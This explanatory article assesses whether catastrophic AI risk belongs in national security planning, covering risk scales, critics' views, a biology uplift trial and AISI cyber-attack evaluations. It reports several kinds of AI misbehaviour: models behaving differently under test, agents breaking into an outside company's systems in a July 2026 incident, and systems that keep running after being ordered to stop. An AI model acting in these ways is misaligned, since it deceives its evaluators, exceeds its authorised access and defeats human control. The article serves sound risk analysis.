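# Catastrophic AI Risk as a National Security Concern

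## What catastrophic AI risk and national security mean

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that an artificial intelligence system causes, or helps people cause, mass loss of life or economic collapse on a scale that at first overwhelms a state's highest level of response. The usual examples are an epidemic engineered with a model's help, a financial meltdown set off by trading software, and an exchange of strikes after an error in an automated command system. Governments have jointly used the word "catastrophic" about AI since at least November 2023, when 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in the United Kingdom. People disagree about whether defence ministries, intelligence services and emergency planners should prepare for such events as they do for nuclear war and pandemics. Some critics think the danger is overstated, while others accept it but think security institutions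 are the wrong ones to handle it.

### A scale of crises

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes "catastrophic" from "existential" events, which much of the public argument treats as the same. It sorts crises by how well a state can respond to them. An emergency calls for local crisis management, and a disaster calls for regional crisis management. A catastrophe requires the highest levels of state response, and even then the state at first manages the effects badly or not at all, so many people die or the economy suffers large-scale damage. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

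The 2017 London Bridge attack belongs at the lowest level because one city's emergency services could deal with the scene, even though the attack killed people and shocked the country. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was a disaster, though "regional" is a loose description of an event that affected two countries. COVID-19 was a catastrophe by any definition, but no event in recorded history has reached the highest level.

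An event's place on CNAS's scale depends on both the event and who has to respond to it. The same flood may be a disaster in a rich state and a catastrophe in a poor one, and good preparation can move an event down a step. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) uses a similar idea, that a hazard escalates to global catastrophe only where there are matching vulnerabilities and exposed populations.

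Other definitions are based on damage alone. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, use the legal scholar Richard Posner's definition of a catastrophic risk as an event of low or unknown probability that would inflict enormous losses, often not only in money. Posner put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of this category. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) scores impact from 1 to 5, according to the worst consequence on any of seven dimensions such as human welfare, essential services and the economy, and labels a 5 "catastrophic". A nationwide power cut and a major loss of drinking water both score 5. The British label therefore probably covers some events that CNAS would class as disasters.

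"Existential" is used even more loosely. The ministerial foreword to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), an implementation report, describes biological risks as "an existential threat to our way of life" and cites COVID-19 as proof. COVID-19 fell far short of existential on CNAS's scale. CNAS wants to keep catastrophic and existential risks separate partly because it regards catastrophic risks as nearer and less speculative, and therefore as a proper concern for security officials.

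### Threats and hazards

A scale of magnitude doesn't show where a crisis comes from. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) distinguishes hazards from threats. A hazard is a natural or man-made source of harm that nobody directs at a target. A threat has a target and comes from an actor with both the intent and the capability to do damage, while an adversary may have the intent without the capability.

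Official sources do not use "threat" and "hazard" consistently. The same lexicon has an entry for "intentional hazard", with cyber attacks as the example, and *Definitions*, a page from the US emergency management agency FEMA, gives a meaning of "threat" that includes natural occurrences. It is still worth reserving "threat" for cases where an actor intends the harm and "hazard" for cases where no person or state does, because the two require different work.

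The 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk shows how little a harm can reveal about its source. That spring, someone at a Soviet military compound removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours without it, and spores drifted over a ceramics plant and a nearby town. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, but witnesses spoke of about 105 dead. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

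In September and October 2001, letters carrying spores of the same bacterium went through the US mail. They contaminated 35 commercial mail rooms and several postal centres, and 22 people fell ill, five of whom died, according to *Multigeneration Cross-Contamination of Mail with Bacillus anthracis Spores*. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* attributes the letters to a civilian employee of a US Army infectious disease institute, but no court ever tested that claim. The accident killed about thirteen times as many people as the attack. If the attribution is right, both releases started inside a state's own defence establishment.

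An anthrax release requires much the same drugs and hospital beds whether it was accidental or deliberate, but the means of prevention differ. A working filter and an accurate maintenance log would have prevented the Sverdlovsk leak, while preventing the anthrax letters called for staff vetting and police work. DHS uses the term "adaptive risk" for threats from people who intend harm, because they change their behaviour in response to defences, unlike natural hazards such as tornadoes. The UK Government estimates the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years but uses two years for malicious risks because they change faster.

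A worked example in the lexicon combines a threat and a hazard in one calculation. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone attacks a facility, a 10% chance that the guards fail to stop the attack and a 30% chance that the security equipment fails as well. The chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.15%. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of a natural disaster that does the same damage. The facility avoids damage only if neither happens, so the chance of damage is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9985), or 20.12%. With these invented figures, the hazard accounts for almost all of the risk. But the chance of a disaster doesn't depend on the guards, while the chance of an attack may rise if an attacker learns that the guards are poor. DHS warns that where human will is involved, the probability of an event may depend on its consequences.

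AI fits this division imperfectly. A system that escapes human control is a hazard, since no person or state wants the outcome, but it might respond to countermeasures much as an opponent would. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a standard security formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, but concedes that the terms start to merge for very capable systems, because a vulnerability such as weak oversight could produce a system that is itself a threat.

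### Four classes of danger

There is no agreed list of AI dangers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys earlier attempts to categorize them and calls the categories fairly subjective. One scheme it cites lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, while another sorts risks by who is accountable and has six types. For security planning, four classes cover most of the dangers.

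- Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by people to cause harm, for instance to make a pathogen or to break into the controls of a power grid.
- Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human authority and people cannot readily stop or correct it.
- Accidents and escalation in military use happen when armed forces rely on AI in weapons, intelligence or command, and a fault or a misreading starts or widens a conflict that no government wanted.
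- Concentration of power is the use of the most capable systems by a small group, whether a company, a faction or a government, to free itself from the checks that others place on it.

The classes overlap. For example, Dubber and Lazar worry that a state could deliberately build autonomous cyber weapons and then be unable to recall them, which would be a loss of control with a military origin.

### Two meanings of national security

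In the narrow sense, national security is the defence of the state against hostile actors. American secrecy law comes close to this definition. The Classified Information Procedures Act, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (1980), equates national security with "the national defense and foreign relations of the United States", and the White House used almost the same words in Executive Order 12958, a later order on classified information, since lapsed. Both texts show how lawyers define the term, but they exist to settle which papers an official may keep secret, so they are weak evidence of what planners should prepare for.

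In the broad sense, national security means protecting the population from any grave harm, whatever its source. The British government uses this sense. Ministers keep a classified National Security Risk Assessment, and the UK Government's *About the National Risk Register* explains that the assessment covers malicious risks, accidents and natural hazards. The public version of July 2026 has 95 entries and puts heatwaves and flooding on the same chart as terrorism and a nuclear miscalculation between other states. Some American institutions also define security broadly. CNAS counts a catastrophe as a security matter because of what it would do to the nation's health and economy, and DHS lists earthquakes and public health emergencies among the incidents that concern "homeland security".

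Applied to the four classes, the two meanings give different results:

| Danger | Narrow meaning | Broad meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Included where a hostile state or terrorist group is responsible | Included |
| Loss of control | Included where the system is a military one, or where a foreign power's system does the damage | Included |
| Accidents and escalation in military use | Included | Included |
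| Concentration of power | Included where a rival state gains the power | Included in part |

The choice between the narrow and broad meanings of national security matters most when a private company in the planner's own country loses control of an AI system. Such a case involves no enemy, no foreign government and perhaps no crime. Under the narrow meaning, a regulator would handle it, if anyone did, while under the broad meaning it is a national security concern like pandemics and grid failure.

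Concentration of power is hard to fit under either definition. It need not kill anyone, so a method based on casualties and economic cost can miss it, although the British register now has an entry on interference with democracy. Neither definition deals well with cases where the government itself is gathering the power, which it may do through the security services.

### The defence and security communities

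National security involves several kinds of institution that work in different ways. Defence ministries and the armed forces prepare to fight and to deter attacks. Intelligence services work mostly in secret to find out what other states and armed groups intend. Homeland security and civil protection bodies prepare for emergencies at home, and much of their work, such as providing fuel, hospital beds, shelter and communications, is the same whatever the cause. A national security council, or its equivalent, brings the heads of these bodies together with the head of government, who can settle disputes between them.

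The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June 2026 directive on AI in the "national security enterprise", shows who belongs to that enterprise in the United States through its list of fifteen addressees. They include the secretaries of state, war, energy and homeland security, the heads of national intelligence, the CIA and the FBI, the national cyber director and the president's advisers on national and homeland security, but not the secretary of health. British planning against biological threats is broader. The UK Government covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks in one strategy, and has the health, environment and science departments lead parts of it, along with the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office. Britain also has a separate statute for civil protection, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which the UK Government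 (2026) describes as the national framework for crisis response and which is due for review.

"The security community should prepare for AI" can mean quite different things. It might mean that an intelligence service should watch a foreign weapons programme. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) instead calls for emergency planning of the kind that civil protection bodies already do.

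### What frontier models could do in 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers build these models from algorithms, very large amounts of data and industrial-scale computing power, then often connect them to software tools so that they can carry out multi-step tasks as "agents". According to the Federation of American Scientists, by May 2026 the leading systems could search and summarise large bodies of text, write and debug software, analyse scientific material, produce realistic synthetic images and sound, and help users plan scientific or operational projects.

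Models did these things unevenly. A model might solve a hard programming problem once and then fail on a similar one, and high scores on standard tests hid slower progress in consistency. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to security risks. A high score on virology questions does not show that a model can help someone carry out harmful laboratory work. A low score can also mislead if the danger appears only when a motivated user connects the model to tools. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested. The Federation, which wrote with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme AI risks, adds that more capable models may appear before an evaluation is finished. Its description of what models could do in May is best read as the minimum to expect by autumn.

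Official assessments have moved in the same direction. In June 2024 CNAS judged that AI systems did not yet significantly alter catastrophic risk in any single domain, at least not obviously. By July 2026 the UK Government was telling emergency planners that AI can automate the launch of cyber attacks, speed them up and lower the barrier to entry. In its biological security report, the government credited a Cambridge team with the first vaccine designed entirely by AI, and warned that the same advances, together with cheaper gene synthesis and laboratory robots, give more people the skills for high-risk research at low cost. The government did not claim in either document that such a catastrophe is likely.

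The Federation distinguishes three camps in the dispute over what comes next. The first regards AI as largely an illusion created by marketing and investment, and fears waste and distraction. The second regards it as a powerful but normal technology, like electricity, that will spread through institutions over decades and do its damage through brittle systems and misplaced trust. The third expects far more autonomous systems that people may be unable to control. Officials in the second and third camps will worry about who gets the tools and how well they work, but those in the third must also ask whether the system could become an actor in its own right.

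## The argument for including catastrophic AI risk in national security planning

The case for bringing catastrophic AI risk into national security planning has four premises:

1. Preventing catastrophic harm to a population is a purpose of national security, whatever causes the harm.
2. Advanced AI has a chance of causing such harm that is too large to ignore.
3. Security institutions have things that others lack: secret intelligence, weapons expertise, the means to trace an attacker, secure places for testing, and emergency authority.
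4. Preparing early costs less than it is likely to save.

People can accept some of these claims and reject others. For instance, an official may agree that AI is dangerous but think a regulator should deal with it.

### Whether security covers harm from any cause

Most of the disasters that CNAS expects AI to contribute to, such as nuclear escalation, biological attack and financial meltdown, are ones the US government already treats as security priorities. Its case for including AI therefore depends little on its broad definition of security, which covers every catastrophic risk.

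One objection to the broad definition is that it makes every danger a security matter. Heart disease kills far more people than terrorism does, and agencies that have to watch every danger will watch none of them well. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) raises this concern in the foreword to its public Annual Threat Assessment, which advises caution "about thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens us". Yet the agencies begin the assessment with drugs, crime and migration, and report more than 38,000 American deaths from synthetic opioids in the year to September 2025. Drug traffickers aim to make money rather than to kill, so even a list written with this objection in mind goes well beyond hostile attack.

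Two limits keep the definition usable. The event must be large enough to count as a catastrophe in CNAS's sense, which excludes heart disease, and security bodies must be able to do something about the danger that others can't.

Pandemics meet both criteria. COVID-19 was large enough, and intelligence officers and weapons experts have work to do before anyone knows whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. Britain already plans for all three kinds of outbreak together, and even the American assessment mentions the unintentional release of pathogens in its chapter on weapons of mass destruction.

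Climate change is harder to classify as a security concern. It is large enough, and emergency planners can prepare for the floods and heatwaves on the British register, but a defence ministry has little say over the power stations, farms and vehicles that produce the emissions. The 2026 American assessment has no chapter on climate and mentions extreme weather mainly as a driver of migration from poorer countries. British planners do include climate change, and they have not ended up treating every social problem as a matter of security.

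AI resembles both cases. An epidemic engineered with a model's help would require much the same work as any other suspicious outbreak. A company's careless handling of its own systems is more like emissions, because the danger comes from a commercial activity that the security services have few means of changing.

### Whether the chance is too large to ignore

Whether a risk is too large to ignore depends on how much risk people will tolerate as well as how likely it is. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, and a majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they personally found acceptable. This doesn't show how high they thought the risk was, because a respondent who estimates 1% and would tolerate 0.5% counts the same as one who estimates 30% and would tolerate 10%.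 The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also supported the survey. The result is still some evidence that the worry extends beyond AI companies and campaigners to people who work in security. Experts disagree widely about the probability, and there are three common reasons for thinking the alarm is misplaced.

#### The intelligence agencies' view

The journalist Ken Klippenstein argues in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026) that US intelligence agencies do not seem alarmed about AI. He writes that in the intelligence community's view "AI simply magnifies threats that are already there". He finds only three passages about the dangers of AI in the 2026 intelligence assessment, none of which mentions extinction or superintelligence. He also cites a Homeland Security assessment with five AI problems, including disinformation, cyber crime and the spread of chemical and biological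 knowledge, and points out that nearly all of them are older than AI.

The agencies' own text only partly supports Klippenstein's word "magnifies". Most of their section on AI concerns competition with China, advanced chips and the use of AI in choosing military targets. In the few sentences about danger, the agencies write that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and that engineers should reduce the risks of autonomous systems before anyone deploys them widely. Gabbard (2026), the director of national intelligence, went further when she presented the assessment to the Senate in March and spoke of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". A machine that acts against people on its own is a new source of harm, not just a magnified version of an existing threat. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI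 as a top global threat in new report* (2026) is closer to Klippenstein, and describes AI in the assessment as a force that shapes the threats from China, Russia and terrorist groups. It also found AI far more prominent than in the two previous editions.

An omission from the agencies' assessment is weak evidence that they see no danger. They concentrate on threats "primarily during the next year", so they might barely mention a danger they expected in 2029. They also publish only what they can declassify. Politics seems to affect the contents too. Defense One notes that AI-made disinformation, a large topic at the 2024 hearing, had almost disappeared by 2026, after the administration and its party had dismantled efforts to counter it. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) also faults the agencies for understating cyber risks.

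Even if Klippenstein is right that AI only magnifies existing threats, that is a weak reason for calm, because magnification can turn a remote risk into a serious one. If 100 people in the world know how to start an epidemic, and each has one chance in 100,000 of doing it in a given year, the annual risk is about 0.1%. If AI gives the same knowledge to 10,000 people who are no more dangerous individually, the risk rises to nearly 10%, even though the pathogen, the method and the motive are all old. These figures are invented, and the real number of capable people is unknown. The Federation of American Scientists adds that AI is changing how global risks interact. CNAS gives an example: AI tools can degrade public information, which makes any catastrophe harder to manage, including one that AI had no part in causing.

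#### The Pentagon official's rejection

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had left the AI developer Anthropic, wrote on social media that people inside the industry believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts drew more than 150 million views. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning at a defence industry conference on 10 September. He described a "doom loop" in which people mix fears of unemployment, data centres, change and the destruction of humanity, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). He said that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could reduce the harms.

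Michael's explanation of why people are afraid doesn't settle whether they are right to be. By proposing remedies, he also concedes that there are harms to mitigate, and one of those remedies, engagement between companies and government, is part of what advocates of planning want. He also has a stake in the matter, since he leads the Pentagon's push to adopt AI faster and helped run negotiations with Anthropic over safeguards on military use. Those negotiations broke down before the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Coxon's post is poor evidence too, because it reports what unnamed insiders believe. The exchange shows that a powerful official would resist planning around extinction, but it doesn't help planners estimate how likely extinction is.

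#### The case against "p(doom)"

"P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, think talk of it has made the debate worse. They claim no expertise in AI. They advise tracing how each disaster would actually happen and checking the assumptions behind any number that looks precise.

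They apply this to a 2025 study of extinction scenarios by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, though it might kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. It found extinction through very potent greenhouse gases plausible, if an AI could make them in bulk undetected. In response, they ask why an AI able to take over that much industry in secret could not make more warheads.

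They also object that "misalignment" is an incoherent idea. The term usually describes a system whose behaviour departs from what people intend, but in their view it presupposes a single human will for the model to follow, and people apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. They add that every well-known incident happened while developers were deliberately testing a model's limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products with reasonable safeguards.

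The point about terms is fair, but loss of control can be defined without agreeing on human values. If a system keeps running after the person in charge has ordered it to stop, it is out of control whatever anyone thinks of its goals. The point about testing is weaker. The writers compare these episodes to test flights, which push a prototype aircraft until something fails. But a failed test flight can harm people on the ground, and in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which the writers discuss, the agents being tested broke into an outside company's systems. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, which helps to explain the break-in but would not limit the harm from a more capable system in the same position.

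The writers think the chance of a catastrophe well short of extinction is reason enough to act. They accept that governments, criminals and others could do terrible damage with AI, and they call a nuclear holocaust brought on by AI "unthinkable even if it wouldn't cause human extinction". They complain that concern about extinction has drawn attention away from such cases. CNAS takes much the same position from within the security establishment. It thinks catastrophic risks deserve planning, but it tells officials to "resist the temptation to over-fixate on worst-case scenarios", partly because it wants the United States to stay ahead in a technology it regards as indispensable.

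### What security institutions have that others lack

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, calls AI risk "a public problem in private hands". The government is responsible for protecting the country, while the AI companies understand how the models work.

The clearest case for a government role is testing AI models for nuclear risks. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the American nuclear stockpile, to assess whether Anthropic's models pose such risks. A company can ask its model how to build a nuclear bomb, but only people with access to classified information can judge how good the answer is. Testing a model's expertise in biological weapons raises the same difficulty, though much more of the relevant science is public.

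Intelligence matters when another state hides an accident, as the Soviet Union did at Sverdlovsk. CNAS judged in 2024 that AI catastrophes were especially likely to start in China, because the Communist Party is in a hurry to develop AI, has handled past crises badly and censors news of accidents. The best-known incident of 2026 involved an American company, so the emphasis on China now looks less justified. But if a dangerous failure happened in a secretive state, intelligence might be the only way for foreign governments to learn of it early.

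Private incentives are another reason to include catastrophic AI risk in national security planning. The five leading American developers have published frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities, but all are voluntary and become more expensive to follow as models improve. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google promised to report publicly on its systems' capabilities and on who had helped assess them. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, it published a brief account three weeks late and took more than a month to produce a fuller safety evaluation. Sixty British parliamentarians were among those who criticized the company.

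However, governments do not yet have some of these advantages. Private firms own almost 94% of American AI computing capacity, by Egan and colleagues' count. The practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues agreed that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. Attribution also has limits. Satellites can detect a missile launch and nuclear forensics can help to trace a bomb, but cyber attacks and slow-acting biological weapons are much harder to trace, and an accident has no culprit. Emergency authority often belongs to civil bodies, as it does under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, so it supports a role for the state but does not show that the military or intelligence agencies should fill it.

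The premise is therefore well supported for weapons and foreign programmes, but much weaker for an accident at a domestic company, where the company's own engineers know the most about the system.

### Whether early preparation pays

Preparing for an AI catastrophe is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to avert. That expected saving is the chance of a catastrophe while the preparations last, multiplied by the loss it would cause and the share of that loss the preparations would avert. For example, a hypothetical $1 billion programme that would avert a tenth of a $1 trillion loss breaks even if the chance of the catastrophe is 1%.

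Preparing can therefore be worthwhile, but a government may still do better to wait, because it may learn something. Suppose it delays the same programme for a year. If there is a 0.5% chance that the delay leads to the catastrophe, waiting costs $500 million on average. If there is also a 20% chance that the year's evidence shows the programme to be unnecessary, waiting saves $200 million on average. That is less than the expected cost, so the government should start now. If the chance of catastrophe is only 0.1%, waiting costs $100 million on average and is the better choice. The decision depends on how fast the danger is growing, how long the preparations take, and how much anyone is likely to learn in the meantime.

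Egan and colleagues think these considerations favour an early start. AI changes faster than governments usually make policy, and good safeguards take time to build. They also expect a disaster to bring a public backlash that would hold AI back for decades, as they believe happened to nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. They estimate that accidents and pollution would have killed about 5,300 people in 2024 in a world run entirely on nuclear power, compared with 4.4 million in a world run entirely on coal.

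The comparison overstates the harm done by the backlash, since no country was choosing between all nuclear and all coal. It also excludes the cost of building reactors as a reason for the halt. The basic point holds without the numbers, because the accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody and still did great damage to the industry.

The main risk on the other side is clumsy regulation, which the same authors take seriously. They cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that the European Union's AI Act could reduce productivity gains from AI by 15%. They also note that Europe's share of notable AI models fell from just under a fifth in 2021 to 5.2% in 2024. The Act only came into force in August 2024, so it can hardly have caused that fall, although they also blame older rules on data and online services. These are harms from restricting companies. Planning in the narrower sense of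 exercises, tests, contingency plans and staff who know whom to call demands much less of developers. Much of it would also be useful in an epidemic or a power cut unrelated to AI. The fourth premise is most convincing for such preparations.

### The claim from Los Alamos

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Nicholas Generous, Brian Cook and Jason Pruet call for much more than contingency plans. Generous and Cook work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and Pruet is a guest scientist there. They argue that security "cannot be preserved on the present course", meaning with the weapons and defences that the United States has already planned and funded.

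Proponents start by comparing how fast a country can build its defences with how fast science gives its adversaries new options. Defences take a long time to build. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. Planners could accept such delays as long as they could roughly predict the science.

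The authors imagine an analyst in about 2010 or 2015 who extends the trends of the day and so fails to foresee two advances made with AI. Researchers were finding about 2,500 new stable inorganic compounds a year, so they would have needed 160 years to find the nearly 400,000 that an AI system identified by 2023. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional ones. With computing speed doubling every 18 months, better hardware alone would not have delivered that gain until 2045.

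AI has also lowered the cost of trying to break codes. By one estimate, half a dozen mathematicians might spend a year and about a million dollars on one promising idea. AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At about 30 cents an attempt, the agents are more cost-effective even if each attempt is a million times less likely to succeed.

That calculation works only where checking an answer takes little effort, as is often the case in code-breaking. A new armour or missile has to be built and tested, and a list of predicted compounds is only an early step towards that. The calculation also assumes that the thousand attempts differ enough to fail for different reasons. The examples were also chosen from fields in which AI had done unusually well.

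They acknowledge that, as far as they know, AI has produced no breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, and that it does not yet appear to let small groups threaten the nation's survival. They argue that a rival would keep such a breakthrough secret. That is true, but it is equally true of any threat nobody has seen, so it does not make this one more likely. Their main proposal, an "AI Factory for Defense Science" at the national laboratories, would also bring money to institutions like their own.

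The paper is more persuasive on deterrence. A threat of retaliation works on an adversary who notices it, weighs the consequences and changes course, and an AI system outside human control might do none of these. The paper accepts that such a system may be unlikely in the near term, but recommends that the government study the problem on a machine with no outside connections and have trained teams and resources ready in advance. Even a small probability is enough to support this part of the argument, because no existing defence plan covers the case. The paper lacks the evidence about rivals' progress needed to support its broader claim that the present course must fail.

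### Monitoring, planning and ranking

Three conclusions can follow from the four premises. Governments might monitor AI risk, plan for it alongside other catastrophic risks, or rank it above those risks. Each conclusion requires stronger premises than the one before.

| Conclusion | Purpose of security | Chance of catastrophe | What security bodies add | Cost of preparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the risk | The narrow meaning is enough for foreign programmes and hostile users | Nobody can rule it out | Intelligence and secure testing | Small beside existing budgets |
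| Plan for it alongside other catastrophic risks | The broad meaning, limited by scale | Comparable with risks already in the plans | Weapons expertise and emergency response as well | Less than the expected saving |
| Rank it above other catastrophic risks | The broad meaning | Higher than for nuclear war or pandemics, or with worse results | More than they add against those risks | A better return than the same money would bring elsewhere |

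The case for monitoring holds despite all three doubts. Klippenstein, Michael and the Breakthrough Journal's writers all accept that AI can cause or worsen real harm, and a government needs monitoring to find out which of them is closest to the truth.

Planning needs a firmer estimate, but it doesn't require a belief in superintelligence or extinction. If AI mostly magnifies older threats, planners could address much of the risk by revising their existing plans for epidemics, cyber attacks and nuclear crises, though loss of control would still need its own plan. CNAS's position fits this middle conclusion.

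Ranking AI first requires comparisons that the four premises do not include. Someone who shares Coxon's fears could rank it first because of the size of the loss alone. Anyone else would have to show that AI is more likely than nuclear war or a natural pandemic to kill on that scale, and that an extra dollar would do more against AI than against either of those threats. Generous and colleagues come closest to treating AI as the overriding problem for defence, but they assess present plans against what AI may do to those plans and never compare AI with a pandemic.

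## The dangers planners are asked to prepare for: attacks using AI and loss of control

Officials need to know what sort of event to expect, whether their government only monitors AI risk or writes plans for it. They need to handle misuse and loss of control very differently, because only misuse involves a person who intends the harm. The best evidence on biological attacks is a laboratory trial, while the evidence on cyber attacks comes mostly from simulated networks. The evidence on loss of control comes mostly from tests that went wrong in the summer of 2026.

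### Biological attack, from intent to release

Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to get through several stages, and failure at any of them ends the attempt.

- Intent: a person or group decides to cause mass harm and sticks to the decision.
- Planning: they choose a pathogen and work out how to make and spread it.
- Acquisition: they obtain materials, equipment and somewhere to work without drawing attention.
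- Laboratory work: they make the pathogen, and notice and correct their mistakes.
- Production and release: they make enough of it, keep it viable and expose people to it.

A model could help most with planning, where the obstacle is knowledge, and with laboratory work, where it could explain to a novice why an experiment failed. It could advise on what to buy, but it can't receive the materials or handle the equipment. It doesn't supply the motive, though it might strengthen one. If a civilian employee of a US Army institute did send the anthrax letters of 2001, that person needed none of this help. Uplift matters because it could give outsiders some of the expertise that such an insider already has.

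Small gains at several stages could multiply, because every stage has to succeed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a novice has a 10% chance of success at each of three technical stages, and therefore a one in 1,000 chance of completing all three. A model that doubles the chance at one stage raises the overall chance to two in 1,000, while a model that doubles it at all three raises it to eight in 1,000. Researchers therefore need to measure how much a model helps at each stage, as well as count the people who finish.

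### The laboratory trial

Leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, outperform experts on written tests about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied whether that knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. They gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts.

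The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Neither group had any technical training from the study beyond safety. Participants received only objectives, and had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that included useless ones. Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though they used a virus that serves as a carrier in gene therapies.

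The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be meaningful, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if AI helped.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

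The partial results favour AI a little. Among people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Because so few people had finished, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than one fixed in advance.

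If AI separately made people 1.4 times as likely to complete each of three tasks, they would be almost three times as likely to complete all three. The same statistical model estimated a gain of about 1.3 times for the three core tasks together, with an upper limit of 2.35, so the trial gives little sign that gains multiply across tasks.

Judging by the records of what participants typed, AI may have helped so little partly because models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, errors a beginner may not know enough to spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. People with AI lost some faith in it between the second and eighth weeks, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

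A real attacker would have to buy materials, set up a laboratory and join the tasks into one continuous project, none of which the trial's participants did. But an attacker might also have years to spend, or helpers, or a degree in biology. Trained people may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The trial included no trained people, so it gives planners little evidence about the threat from a disgruntled professional.

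The larger problem is the age of the models. Participants worked mainly with systems released before August 2025, with their safety filters off. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and note that newer AI tools for biologists make fewer of the sequence errors that held people back. (The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.) In the summer of 2025, AI was not giving novices the skills of a virologist, at least within eight weeks. It would be rash to assume the same of late-2026 models, given what happened in cyber security over the same period.

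### Cyber attack on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models, often before their release. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

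AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a multi-step cyber test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises.

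Those figures were out of date within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In February, AISI had used a separate set of shorter tasks to estimate that the length of task a model can complete four times out of five was doubling every 4.7 months. Both new models beat that trend. The estimate is rough because it depends on only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

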